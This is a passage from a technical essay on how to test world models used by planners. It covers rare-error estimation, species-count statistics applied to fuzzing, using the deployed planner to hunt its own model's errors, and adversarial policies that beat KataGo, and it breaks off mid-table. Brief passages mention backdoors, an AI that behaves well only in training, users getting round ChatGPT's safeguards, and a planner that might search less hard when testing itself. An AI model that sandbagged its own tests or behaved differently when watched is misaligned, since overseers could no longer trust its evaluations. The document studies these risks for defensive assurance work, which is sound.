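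When overestimates and underestimates counted roughly equally, this was more accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and about level on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more, the recombining method could come out ahead, which matters for safety because it tends to err on the cautious side. Parulekar and Liu also point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities before scoring them. Nobody could do this for a deployed model whose failure rate is unknown.

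All this work is on small models and single tokens. The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, hopes such estimates will eventually help with worst-case behaviour, including that of an AI that behaves well only when it seems to be in training.

World models pose a further difficulty. These methods estimate how often a model produces a particular output, but an error is an output that doesn't match reality. The prediction "the robot reaches the packing area" is common and usually correct. It is wrong when a glass door blocks the way, and nothing inside the model represents the door.

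The methods might work for predictions that are wrong whatever the input, such as a robot jumping 10 metres in one step or passing through a wall on its own map. If the estimated probability of such an error were one in a trillion for a random course of action, a planner choosing among 9,000 of them would encounter it at most about once in 110 million plans. Supporting the same claim by testing alone would take 3 trillion tests without an error. But the estimate can be too low, in which case the planner could encounter the error more often.

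Wu and Hilton note that a second model could judge the output. A team could define the rare event as "the trusted simulator disagrees by more than 5 centimetres" and apply the estimator to the model and simulator together. Neither paper tries this, and it would probably require a simulator whose internals are as open to analysis as the model's. It would also do little against a backdoor. The estimated probability would be tiny, and correct for random inputs, but someone with the key could deliberately choose inputs that trigger the backdoor.

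### Situations that do not exist yet

A world model will make a prediction about next year's warehouse, but nobody can run next year's warehouse to check it.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that drives a million miles without human intervention. This is good evidence that the car is safe, but only while other drivers behave as they did during the test. If they get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the evidence no longer applies. Similarly, warehouse staff may learn that the robot always stops for people and begin to step out in front of it.

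This is a different problem from a planner that tries unusual actions. The ratio *C* allows for the planner choosing a course more often than the falsifier did, provided the course still has the same outcome. When people change their behaviour, the same drive through the same aisle ends differently, and no value of *C* corrects for that. Dalrymple and colleagues think designers should assume that conditions will shift, because using powerful AI is itself likely to create new situations.

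Their other example is weaker evidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. This shows how quickly the public can find flaws that a test team missed, but more or better testers might have found them beforehand.

Testers can observe some reactions before deployment, for example by running five robots for three months and watching how the staff adapt. But the staff may respond differently to 500 robots, and a trial among real workers is already a small deployment.

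A more robust answer is to avoid predicting what people will do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model should list a set of things people might do, without probabilities, and that the verifier should check the plan against every one. The check then covers whatever habits people develop, as long as they are in the set.

The guarantee requires the robot to move cautiously. Suppose a person may step out from behind any shelf at up to 2 metres per second, and the robot must have stopped before anyone comes within half a metre. A robot that travels at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared takes one second and 1 metre to stop. The person covers 2 metres in that time, so the robot needs 3.5 metres of clear space. Where shelves could hide someone 1.5 metres away, it has to slow to about 0.8 metres per second. If someone runs faster than 2 metres per second,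 the guarantee no longer holds.

### Errors that the reference shares

No number of tests can reveal an error that the model and the reference share, as the simulator built from the robot's own laser scans showed.

A clean campaign can slightly raise the probability that the model and the reference share an error. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has an error the reference lacks, and a 2% chance that it has one they share. If a campaign with a power of 0.99 against unshared errors finds none, the chance of an unshared error falls to about 0.1%. The chance of a shared error rises from 2% to 2.2%, because unshared errors have been mostly ruled out.

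Logged data can also share a model's error when it omits information that the drivers used. Suppose staff drive carts through the opening only when they can see that its glass door is open, and the logs record the cart's position but not the state of the door. Every logged drive through the opening succeeds, so a model trained on the logs predicts success. Comparing the model with more of these logs, however many, confirms the prediction. The planner has no information about the door, so it sends the robot through at night when the door is shut.

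The obvious response is to check the model against a reference built from different sources. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two components fail independently, each at most once in *n* cases, both fail together at most once in *n*² cases. If a laser scan and a person with a tape measure each miss a glass door one time in 100, and their errors are independent, both miss it only one time in 10,000. But if the person starts from a printout of the laser map and checks only the walls marked on it, the chance that both miss the door is close to one in 100.

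Testers can also vary the simulator at random, for instance by adding obstacles that the robot's sensors can't detect. This shows how badly a plan would fail if there were a glass door, but not whether there is one, and the testers still have to think of invisible obstacles first. A model built on verified physics, the most ambitious approach that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, could likewise predict what happens when a robot hits glass, but not whether a particular building has glass doors.

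Driving the real route is the most direct test, but its result depends on the instruments. If the robot measures distance by counting wheel turns, and its wheels keep slipping after it reaches the glass, it will record a completed 15-metre drive that matches the prediction. A camera on the ceiling would show the robot still at the door.

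## Can the rate of new finds tell how many errors remain?

Some errors are beyond the reach of any practical search, but a campaign's results suggest how many of the others it has missed. If a falsifier keeps finding new errors, many more probably remain. Once nearly every failure repeats an earlier one, the falsifier has probably found most of the errors it can find.

Ecologists reason the same way when they estimate how many species live in a forest they can only sample. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Corbet returned from two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya, where he had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. He asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would catch in another two years. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015) retell the story in *Estimating the number of unseen species* and give the answer later statisticians settled on, 75. Böhme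 (2018) applied these statistical methods to software testing in *STADS*.

### Singletons and doubletons

For a world model, each distinct error corresponds to a species and each test to a captured specimen. Tests that show no error all belong to one very common species. A singleton is an error that has appeared in exactly one test, and a doubleton is one that has appeared in exactly two.

Suppose the warehouse falsifier runs 10,000 independent random drives and finds 40 distinct errors, of which 12 are singletons and 6 are doubletons. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next test shows a new error is the number of singletons divided by the number of tests, or 12/10,000 = 0.12%. The reasoning is short:

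1. The tests are independent, so their order doesn't matter. Shuffle them and look at whichever one comes last.
2. That test shows an error that no earlier test showed only if the error is a singleton.
3. Of the 10,000 tests, 12 showed a singleton, so the chance that the last test shows something new is 12/10,000.
4. Test number 10,001 is in almost the same position as test number 10,000, so its chance is about the same.

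This is an estimate of the residual risk for drives like the falsifier's. If the team repairs all 40 errors without introducing new ones, about one random drive in 830 will still encounter an error.

The Chao1 formula, named after the statistician Anne Chao, estimates the total number of errors. It squares the number of errors found exactly once, divides by twice the number found exactly twice, and adds the number of distinct errors seen. Here those counts are 12, 6 and 40, so the estimated total is 40 + 12²/(2 × 6) = 52, and about 12 errors remain undiscovered.

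Both figures are rough when the counts are this small. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, a 2025 paper, cites a proof by Herbert Robbins that the mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is below 1/*n* after *n* tests. For 10,000 tests, that allows a typical error of up to one percentage point, eight times the estimate. A standard approximation for rare finds gives a smaller typical error of √(singletons + 2 × doubletons) divided by the number of tests, which is 0.05 percentage points here. The true chance could therefore easily be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.22%.

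### Why Chao1 gives only a minimum

Chao1 is accurate when the rare errors are all about equally rare. Suppose the model has 33 rare errors and each turns up on average once in 10,000 drives. By chance, about 12 of them won't appear, 12 will appear once, 6 will appear twice and 3 will appear more often. Those are the counts in the example, and Chao1 correctly estimates 12 unseen errors.

Chao1 underestimates the number of unseen errors if some errors are rarer than others. Let *λ* be the average number of times a given error would appear in the campaign. The expected number of unseen errors is the sum of e^(−*λ*) over all errors, the expected number of singletons is the sum of *λ*e^(−*λ*), and the expected number of doubletons is half the sum of *λ*²e^(−*λ*). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the expected singletons is at most the expected unseen errors times twice the expected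 doubletons. Dividing by twice the expected doubletons shows that Chao1's figure is a minimum for the expected unseen errors, and the two are equal only if every error has the same *λ*.

The counts give no corresponding maximum. If the warehouse model had 10,000 more errors, each turning up once in a billion drives, together they would affect one drive in 100,000, and the campaign would have a 90% chance of missing them all. Its counts would then be unchanged, and Chao1 would still give 52 when the true total was 10,052. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) explain in *Reachable Coverage* that this is why Chao declined to give a single best estimate. Some probability always remains for unseen species, and any number of them can share it.

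### How the estimates did on real programs

Böhme tested the estimates with American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a widely used fuzzer that changes existing inputs at random and keeps those that reach new parts of a program. Crashes were too rare to count, so he counted paths, the different routes that inputs take through the code. He ran ten 100-hour campaigns on each of six open-source programs.

His introductory example, an image library called libjpeg-turbo, shows what the estimate adds. After 12 hours, AFL had last found a new path 18 minutes earlier, which suggests that it was running out of new paths. After 24 hours, it had found one 31 seconds earlier, which suggests the opposite. The singletons declined more steadily, from 447 in 63.6 million inputs at 12 hours, which implies a new path about every minute and a half, to 95 in 124.8 million at 24 hours, which implies one every 15 minutes.

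The estimates of the total were less reliable. Böhme reported the Chao1 estimate of the share of all paths that the fuzzer had found, and the third column below is calculated from that share. All the figures come from averages over the ten campaigns.

| Program | Paths found after 6 hours | Estimated total at 6 hours | Paths found after 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| json | 2,612 | about 2,650 | 2,665 |
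| libjpeg-turbo | 2,224 | about 2,340 | 2,623 |
| openssl | 1,041 | about 1,210 | 1,444 |
| libxml2 | 5,071 | about 8,850 | 7,656 |
| ffmpeg | 2,420 | about 3,370 | 2,568 |
| wireshark | 427 | about 436 | 456 |

In four of the six programs, the fuzzer passed the estimated total number of paths within 100 hours. Böhme continued the libxml2 campaigns to 800 hours, and they also passed the estimate for that program, with an average of 10,846 paths. Only the estimate for ffmpeg was much too high.

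Böhme's own assessment is more favorable. Nobody knew the true totals, so he compared earlier estimates with the estimates at 100 hours. He reports that the earlier estimates came within 10% of the later ones in 12 hours for four programs and in 48 hours for the other two. A method that settles on the wrong number would also do well on this measure.

Late in the campaigns, the estimated chance of a new find was at least consistent across runs. The ten runs on any one program gave estimates within a factor of ten of each other, while estimates for different programs differed by factors of 1,000 or more.

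### When the search changes as it goes

The Good–Turing argument relies on shuffling the tests, so every test must come from the same distribution. A guided search breaks this assumption, as it does for the rule of three. Böhme calls the resulting error adaptive bias.

Suppose the falsifier runs 9,000 drives in the wide aisles and finds two singletons. It then discovers that the model predicts badly in narrow aisles, moves its search there, and finds ten more singletons in 1,000 drives. The overall figure is 12/10,000, or 0.12%, but the falsifier is now searching narrow aisles, where its chance of a new find is about 1%.

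In 2018, Böhme thought that this problem faded during a long campaign, because a fuzzer that makes fewer discoveries changes its behaviour less. But in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found that the ordinary estimates substantially understate the risk in campaigns with greybox fuzzers such as AFL, which use feedback about which code each input reached. If an engineer stops when the estimate falls below an allowed level, the campaign might have needed to run orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to fall that low.

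They proposed two kinds of correction, which *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes. The Reset estimate counts only the singletons found since the search's last change or last few changes. In the warehouse, it would count only those found in the narrow aisles. The Mean Local estimate keeps a separate record for each starting input that the fuzzer modifies and averages the results, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks each input. In the 2021 experiments, Mean Local did best, while Reset still sometimes gave figures that were too low.

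Researchers are still working on adaptive bias. According to Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, researchers have recently hypothesised that this bias is smallest when a campaign has as many singletons as doubletons. After a day, the libjpeg-turbo campaign had more than twice as many singletons as doubletons.

### When the campaign has found nothing

A campaign that finds no errors in *n* tests has no singletons (errors seen exactly once), so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next test finds a new error is 0/*n* = 0. But 10,000 drives without an error do not show that the risk is zero.

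The oldest method is Laplace's rule of succession, which Littlewood and Strigini apply to a team's track record. After *n* tests without a failure, it puts the chance that the next test fails at 1/(*n* + 2), or about 0.01% after 10,000 clean drives. The rule of three gives an upper limit rather than an average, so its figure is higher, at 0.03%.

Böhme and his co-authors instead count new kinds of behaviour, which are more common than errors. A test that shows an undiscovered error also shows a new behaviour, if a path with an error counts as different from the same path without one. The chance of meeting any new behaviour is therefore an upper limit on the chance of meeting a new error. After a day, AFL had found no crash in libjpeg-turbo, but 95 paths had each been taken by only one input, which put the limit at about one input in 1.3 million.

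This limit holds on average over many campaigns, so any one campaign can give a figure that is too low. If every drive looks the same until one hits a glass door, there are no singletons before the collision and the estimate is zero again. Lee and Böhme handle this by treating a count of zero singletons as one. Mean Local applies Laplace's rule to each starting input that has no singletons, and assumes a 100% chance of a discovery from any starting input that the fuzzer hasn't yet used. For example, suppose a falsifier picks equally often among three starting routes:

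- It has modified one route 1,000 times and has 5 singletons from it, so the estimate is 0.5%.
- It has modified another 498 times with no singletons, so the estimate is 1/500, or 0.2%.
- It has never modified the last one, so the estimate is 100%.

The average is about 34%, nearly all of it from the unused route.

A team testing a world model would do better to count events in the reference, such as contact with an obstacle, a slipping wheel or a heavy load on a ramp. If it counted the rules that the model applies, it would overlook any rule that the model lacks. Suppose that 15 kinds of event have each occurred once in 10,000 clean drives. The estimated chance that the next drive will show a new kind is then 0.15%, which suggests that the falsifier hasn't yet covered the ordinary variety of the warehouse.

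That figure is five times the rule-of-three limit. With independent tests, the rule-of-three limit is the smaller of the two whenever there are more than three singletons, so counting behaviours doesn't strengthen the safety claim. Counting can still show that testing is finding new behaviours, and it gives some estimate for guided searches, where the rule of three doesn't apply.

The estimates can also be far too high. Lee and Böhme ran unguided fuzzers on four programs with known bugs and compared the estimated risk with the rate at which the fuzzers found new bugs. On average, the Good–Turing estimate was too high by a factor of about 120 to 3,600, depending on the program, and their own improved estimate by a factor of about 40 to 350. These errors are on the safe side, but a team that relies on the estimates will keep testing for much longer than necessary.

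### How far ahead the finds can predict

Without knowing the total number of errors, a team can use the formula that answers Corbet's question to estimate how many new ones a given number of further tests would reveal. Let *t* be the number of further tests divided by the number already run. The estimate is *t* times the singletons, minus *t*² times the doubletons, plus *t*³ times the errors seen three times, and so on. For another two years in Malaya, *t* is 1 and the estimate is 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + …, or 75.

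This estimate works well until the sample has doubled (*t* = 1), then quickly breaks down. For four more years of collecting, *t* is 2, and the 6 species that Corbet had caught 15 times would alone add 6 × 2¹⁵, or 196,608, to the predicted total of new species.

Orlitsky and colleagues stabilized the formula by cutting off the sum at a random point and averaging over the possible cutoffs, which shrinks the erratic later terms. They proved that the resulting estimate is useful until *t* reaches a multiple of the logarithm of the number of tests, and that no method can do substantially better for every possible distribution. For a million tests, the natural logarithm is 13.8, so predictions can extend to about 14 times the sample.

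Even 14 is a generous limit for *t*. The error measure divides the prediction error by the largest possible number of new finds, which is one for every further test. Ignoring constants that the theorem doesn't specify, the mean squared error on this scale is *n*^(−1/*t*), or 0.37 at *t* = 13.8. Always guessing half the maximum gives a mean squared error of at most 0.25. Reducing it to 0.01 requires a *t* of about 3 or less.

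A planner that makes a billion queries exceeds a million tests by a factor of 1,000. The falsifier would need about 56 million tests for a billion queries to fall within even the generous limit.

A better formula cannot remove the limit, as the campaign with 40 errors, 12 singletons and 6 doubletons shows. Those counts fit a model whose rare errors are all equally rare, but they also fit one whose most common error appears about once in 640 drives, with another 28 errors for every tenfold drop in frequency below that. The table shows how many errors random testing would find in each case.

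| Total tests | Errors found if the rare ones are equally rare | Errors found if every tenfold drop in frequency adds 28 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40 | 40 |
| 20,000 | 48 | 48 |
| 100,000 | 52 | 68 |
| 1 million | 52 | 95 |
| 1 billion | 52 | 178 |

The two cases can't be told apart after 10,000 or even 20,000 tests, but they differ by more than a factor of three after a billion. Assuming a particular pattern makes it possible to predict further, as the straight-line forecasts from near misses do, but the prediction is only as good as the assumption. Böhme makes the same point about fitting curves to the number of finds, since curves that fit equally well can imply very different totals.

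### Each new find costs more than the last

Software behaves more like the last column. Liyanage and colleagues examined week-long campaigns by 11 fuzzers on 32 programs, which used more than 100 years of processor time. Only one program showed any sign of reaching a maximum. For most of the others, the amount of code reached grew linearly with the logarithm of time, so each tenfold increase in time added about the same amount of new code. The researchers suggest that this may reflect Böhme's earlier empirical law that the effort needed for new discoveries grows exponentially.

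In the last column, increasing the number of tests from 10,000 to 100,000 finds 28 more errors, and increasing it from 100 million to a billion finds another 28. That last increase is 900 million tests, which would take a single robot about 1,700 years at one minute per drive.

Chao1 is misleading in this situation. It estimates a total of 52 errors after 10,000 tests, 80 after 100,000 and 107 after a million, and each time it implies that 12 remain to be found. Liyanage and colleagues saw this problem in practice when they tried seven estimators of the total, including versions of Chao's. On programs whose true maximum nobody knew, the fuzzers went on to pass the maximums that all seven had predicted.

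The Good–Turing estimate is much more reliable, because it concerns only the next test. In the last column, the chance that the next test finds a new error is always about 12 divided by the number of tests, and the estimate from singletons matches this at every stage. It can therefore help decide when to stop testing. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues consider ending a campaign when it finds fewer than, say, 10 new branches of the program in 15 minutes. But such a rule shows only that more testing would find too little to justify the effort. A million-test campaign may still have missed 83 errors that a billion-query search would reach.

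### What counts as one error?

All these estimates depend on how the team sorts failures into distinct errors. Suppose the 40 errors came from 200 failed drives:

- **By route.** If every failed drive is its own error, there are 200 singletons and no doubletons. The chance of a new error is 2%. Chao1 has a separate formula for when there are no doubletons, and it gives a total of 20,100.
- **By obstacle.** If drives that fail at the same obstacle count as one error, the figures are 0.12% and 52.
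- **By cause.** If all the failures come from three missing rules, such as "glass blocks the robot", and each rule has caused dozens of failures, there are no singletons. The raw estimates are a 0% chance of a new error and a total of 3.

Each of these counts is valid for a different purpose. The 2% is the chance that the next random drive fails, which matters if the team doesn't intend to repair anything. If the team repairs the map one obstacle at a time, it should count obstacles. It should count causes only if a single repair fixes every failure with the same cause, and it should check this by rerunning the failed drives. For example, adding a rule about glass doesn't help if the map still doesn't show where the glass is.

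In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme lists many possible units for software, including lines of code, crashes and leaks of sensitive information. Merging errors can never increase the number of singletons, so a team that merges them after seeing the results can make its estimate as low as it likes. The team should decide what counts as one error before the campaign starts.

One test can also reveal several errors. The number of singletons divided by the number of tests then estimates the average number of new errors per test, which can be much higher than the chance of finding at least one. In an example from Lee and Böhme, a program's first test reaches 23 blocks of code. All 23 are singletons, so the estimated probability of a new find would be 23, although a probability cannot exceed 1.

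Their solution is to count the tests that contain at least one singleton, so that blocks which always appear together count once. They tried this with unguided fuzzing on eight programs and checked each estimate against what an equal number of further tests found. On the font library FreeType, one campaign had 425 singleton blocks after 24 hours, in only 59 separate groups, and 58 tests in the next batch reached new code. Across the eight programs, the typical error was about a fifth of the Good–Turing estimate's. On guided searches, the same idea reduced the error by up to a factor of ten.

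In the warehouse, if the world model leaves out a glass door, it will mispredict the robot's position there and at every later step of the drive. A team that counts each wrong step as a separate error could record 100 singletons from one missing door.

### The estimates apply only to one falsifier

Even a perfect estimate would describe only what this falsifier would find if it kept searching in the same way. Böhme compares a fuzzer's limits to those of an ecologist's equipment. A net misses animals smaller than its mesh, and a light trap misses species that aren't drawn to light. The number of singletons in the catch gives no information about the animals that the equipment can't catch.

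Some errors also lie behind a barrier that the falsifier rarely crosses. Böhme compares them to species that live only on Madagascar, which a survey elsewhere would miss. In software, the barrier is often a particular code that a file must start with, or the program rejects it. On libjpeg-turbo, the number of paths levelled off and then suddenly jumped, which Böhme attributes to crossing such barriers. In a warehouse, the barrier might be a lift. Until a random drive uses it, the falsifier's finds give no information about the upper floor, and the estimates can fall towards zero even if the model is wrong about every aisle there.

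The cart in Aguilar Martín's experiment is a simple example of the gap between random search and a planner. With the wall at its furthest position, a perfect estimate from random falsification would put the residual risk at 0.24%. That figure would be accurate for random runs, but the planner hit the wall every time.

Comparing the finds of two different falsifiers can reveal some of what one of them misses. To turn an estimate of residual risk into a limit on the planner's risk, a team has to multiply it by the ratio *C*. For the planner that keeps the best of 9,000 candidates, *C* can be as high as 9,000, so a residual risk of 0.12% gives no limit because the product exceeds 100%. With that ratio, a 1% limit would require a residual risk of about one in 900,000, which means no more than one singleton for every 900,000 tests.

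## Can the deployed planner be used to search for errors in its own world model?

The factor of up to 9,000 arises because the falsifier and the planner choose actions differently. A team can remove it by using the planner as the falsifier, because the planner already searches as hard as the deployed system will and favours actions whose value its model overestimates.

A team can use the deployed planner to search for errors in its world model in three ways. In normal-task testing, the team gives the planner its deployment tasks and carries out the resulting plans in the reference. In mismatch seeking, the team instead rewards the planner for finding large gaps between the model's predictions and the reference. In repeated repair, the planner searches the model, the team corrects it, and the planner searches it again.

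### Carrying out the planner's normal plans

When one random route in 100,000 leads into the glass door, 10,000 random drives will probably miss it. The planner drives into it on about one plan in 12, so 50 normal tasks have a 99% chance of revealing it.

Over 3,000 tasks, the planner scores 27 million candidates in the model, and the team has to run only the best-scoring candidate from each task in the reference. At one minute per drive, that takes 50 hours.

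If the team samples the 3,000 tasks from the same distribution as in deployment and all 3,000 plans succeed, the failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. This bound needs no correction for distribution shift because the tests come from the planner's own action distribution. With random drives, the worst-case bound would require 27 million error-free drives to reach the same limit.

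A failure rate of 0.1% allows 1,000 failures in the next million tasks. Limiting the expected number to one would take 3 million clean tasks, or nearly six years of driving for one robot. Testing on normal tasks therefore solves the problem of a planner that acts differently from the falsifier, but it is not enough for a system that runs far more often than anyone can test it.

The limit also holds only if the test closely matches deployment. The planner must consider as many candidates as it will in use and replan as often, since Tian and colleagues found that replanning hid most of the failures on one task. If the robot will serve the upper floor in December, the test must include the tasks it will be given then.

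Some errors stay hidden even then. If the planner's second-best route always runs through the glass door, the robot won't take it until a pallet blocks the best route. The team can look for such errors by also driving a few of the second-best routes, though these drives don't count towards the 3,000.

When the team corrects the model after a failure, the planner's behaviour changes, so the count of clean tasks has to start again from zero. Even with restarts, a team that keeps trying may eventually get a clean batch by luck. If the repairs achieve nothing and the true failure rate stays at 0.1%, each batch of 3,000 tasks has a 5% chance of being clean, and the chance of at least one clean batch in 20 attempts is 64%.

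The remedy is to make each attempt harder to pass than the last. The team can allow a 2.5% chance of a lucky pass on the first attempt, half that on the second, and so on, which keeps the total chance at or below 5%. Retrying then takes a modest amount of extra testing. For a limit of 0.1%, the first attempt needs about 3,700 clean tasks, the second 4,400 and the tenth 9,900.

### Training the model on the planner's own runs

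Each run also produces data for improving the model. Control engineers have long worked this way, fitting a model, trying the resulting controller on the real system and collecting more data where it did badly. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned the practice into an algorithm with a guarantee:

1. Use the current model to compute a policy.
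2. Collect new data from the real system. Half come from running that policy, and half from a fixed exploration distribution, such as the actions of a human expert.
3. Add the new data to all the earlier data and refit the model.
4. Repeat for many rounds. At the end, keep the policy with the lowest real cost, or pick one of the policies at random at the start of each run.

The data are split in half because two kinds of model error can make the planner miss a better policy. The planner chose its policy over a rival because the model predicted a lower cost for it. If the rival is really better, the model must have underestimated the cost of the chosen policy, overestimated the cost of the rival, or both. The underestimate comes from errors on the steps that the chosen policy takes, and half of the data are exactly those steps. The overestimate comes from errors on the steps that the rival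 would take, which the exploration data may cover.

The guarantee is:

cost of the best policy found ≤ cost of the rival + planning shortfall + *c* × *H* × (model error + regret)

The planning shortfall is how much worse the planner's policies are than the best ones available in the model. *c* is the rival's concentrability coefficient, measured against the exploration data. *H* converts errors on single steps into total cost. The model error is the lowest average error any model of the chosen type can achieve on all the data, and the regret is how much worse the successive models did than that best model. With a suitable learning method, the regret shrinks to zero as the rounds continue.

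The planner's own coefficient does not appear in this formula. It does appear if the team instead collects all its data in advance, and it can be arbitrarily large. Ross and Bagnell think such bad cases are likely in practice, since planners tend to go where the model has little data.

The guarantee requires that the exploration data cover what a good policy does, that the planner solve its planning problem well on average, and that some model of the chosen type fit all the data. In the warehouse, the robot drives into the glass door, the collision enters the data, and the next map includes a door if the map format can represent one. A smooth formula for the robot's motion can't represent an abrupt stop, so its error would remain. As Ross and Bagnell present it, either the algorithm finds a good policy, or no model of that type fits the data and the team needs a better type.

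They tested the algorithm on a simulated helicopter that had to hover despite random disturbances, using three sources of exploration data. Fitting the model once to exploration data alone worked well with only one of the three sources in each version of the task. The algorithm did well with all three and eventually outperformed the expert controller.

However, the guarantee can require a very accurate model. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and future costs are discounted by 1% per step, so the total cost is at most 100. *H* is then 9,900. If *c* is 10 and the planning shortfall and regret are zero, guaranteeing that the policy stays within 1 unit of the rival requires a deterministic model that is wrong on at most about one step in 200,000.

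The guarantee is also only about average cost, so a policy could satisfy it and still crash once in 10,000 runs. It covers the best policy or the random mixture, whereas a team would normally deploy the last policy. Ross and Bagnell say the last policy often does equally well, but they can guarantee this only if the policies' behaviour stabilises over the rounds. The algorithm therefore improves a model but doesn't certify it, so the team still needs clean tasks that it hasn't used for training.

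### Rewarding the planner for finding mismatches

Mismatch seeking looks for errors that normal tasks would rarely reach, but it loses much of the planner's ability to search many candidates. A planner can score 9,000 candidates because it scores them with the model. The model can't measure its own mismatch, so each candidate needs a reference run.

One way round this is to train a policy over many reference runs until it learns where the model tends to be wrong. *PROWL* did this in the video game Minecraft. Its world model, with 1.3 billion parameters, predicts the next video frames from the player's actions, and it first trained on recordings of people looking for caves. The adversary started as a copy of VPT, an existing policy pretrained on videos of people playing. It then worked in a loop:

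1. The adversary plays an episode in the real game.
2. The world model predicts the same episode from the same actions. The score rises with the error in the predicted frames and in the predicted motion.
3. A buffer keeps the 256 highest-scoring episodes, and the adversary learns from the errors it caused.
4. After every 24 episodes, the world model trains on an even mix of episodes from the buffer and human recordings. The program then rescores the buffer, so that episodes the model now predicts well lose priority.

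A penalty keeps the adversary close to ordinary behaviour by growing as its choices move away from those of the original VPT. With a weak penalty, the adversary learned to swing the camera at roughly twice the speed of the other versions. The world model predicted this movement badly, but training on it did little to improve the model's predictions elsewhere. The other versions also discovered 27 combinations of actions that were absent from both the human recordings and ordinary VPT play, none of which the weakly penalised adversary found.

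To separate the adversary's effect from that of extra training, the researchers ran the same loop with the same amount of compute, but replaced the adversary with the unchanged VPT policy. The table shows how much lower the errors were with the adversary than with this baseline.

| Test episodes | Error in the model's internal representation | Error in predicted motion | Visible difference in the frames |
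|---|---|---|---|
| Three unfamiliar tasks | 2.5% lower | 3.9% lower | 0.8% lower |
| Hardest tenth of those | 1.6% lower | 6.9% lower | 1.3% lower |
| The 27 new combinations of actions | 4.5% lower | 9.1% lower | 3.5% lower |
| Failures found by other adversaries | 5.8% lower | 8.9% lower | 2.6% lower |

These gains are modest, and ordinary play provided much of the improvement. On the unfamiliar tasks, the average error in predicted motion was 28.2 before the extra training, 25.6 after training on ordinary play and 24.6 after training with the adversary. The evidence is also thin, because the team ran each configuration only once, in a single game, and the last row of the table comes from a different configuration than the first three.

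Anchoring the search to human behaviour suits training better than testing. If the deployed planner might swing the camera, a falsifier should report a large error caused by doing so, even if the model can't learn from it. The anchor could also steer the search away from the strange plans that a planner finds. Anchoring the search to the planner's own behaviour would make more sense for a test.

This kind of reward generally risks producing useless failures. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) analyses a game in which a challenger sets problems that a solver rarely solves. It argues that a sufficiently capable challenger has winning strategies that teach the solver nothing useful.

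In the warehouse, a planner rewarded for mismatch might make the robot spin its wheels on a wet patch, where nobody could predict its exact position. To avoid this, the team can run the reference several times on the same input and count only the mismatch that exceeds the spread between those runs.

A team could also give the planner unusual goals and more candidate plans than it will have in use, without changing how it scores them. Plans that the model overrates will tend to win, so the planner would find errors without being rewarded for it, and only the winning plans would need a reference run.

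### The reference, the upgrade and the unwilling tester

All three procedures need a reference in which failure does no serious harm. Failures in Minecraft are harmless, and Imgrund and colleagues ran their scripts in an isolated environment to prevent harm. A warehouse team could hang foam panels where the glass is, or drive the robot slowly. At a quarter of its normal speed, the robot hits an obstacle with a sixteenth of the energy. Slow drives would reveal a missing door, but not that the model underestimates braking distances at full speed. A simulator removes the danger but may share the model's errors. For actions with irreversible effects, such as releasing a chemical outdoors, a simulator may be the only available reference.

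The deployed version may also have more compute, tools or context than the tested one. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, makes the general point that a system's ability to exploit a checker depends on its computing resources and its knowledge of the checker. Extra compute is the easiest difference to allow for, since the team can test at several compute levels, including some above the planned one. The tests should also cover lower levels, because more rounds of search made Tian and colleagues' plans worse on some tasks.

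New tools are harder because an update that lets the robot call the lift adds actions that no test included, and the earlier clean tasks give no evidence about them. Accumulated context causes a similar problem, since a planner that remembers six months of deliveries may choose routes it never chose in 3,000 tests that each started with an empty memory. The claim should therefore specify the version it applies to. Retesting the warehouse planner after an upgrade takes another 50 hours, which is manageable unless the planner changes every week.

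A learned planner might also search less hard when asked to test its own model, especially if it has long-term aims that a failed test would hinder.

### Do repeated repairs run out of errors?

Repairing one error can lead the planner to the next. Suppose the partition has five openings, each on a route of different length, and all have glass doors that are missing from the map. The planner picks the shortest route, and the robot hits the first door. The team adds that door to the map, the planner picks the next shortest route, and the robot hits all five doors before it drives round the partition. A sensible team would check the other openings after the first collision, but to do that it must recognise what the errors have in common.

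Repeated repair soon fixes all the errors in a five-door warehouse, but the game of Go provides evidence about a much larger space of errors. KataGo, a publicly available Go program that plays far better than any human, learned mainly by self-play, meaning from the results of games against itself. This resembles repeated repair on a very large scale. KataGo knows the rules exactly, so its errors come from the neural network that estimates who is winning and suggests moves. It looks ahead with a tree search, measured in visits, and 64 visits per move are enough to make it superhuman.

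Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries by playing them repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversaries could query KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The first took 20 days to train on one GPU, or 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, by getting KataGo to end the game too early.

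The researchers blocked that trick with a rule, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They trained another adversary against the protected version, using 14% as much compute as KataGo's training. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Both adversaries lose to human amateurs.

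KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with such rings. The adversary stopped winning until the researchers trained it further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested this defence and two others. In one, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the usual kind was causing the weakness.

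| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
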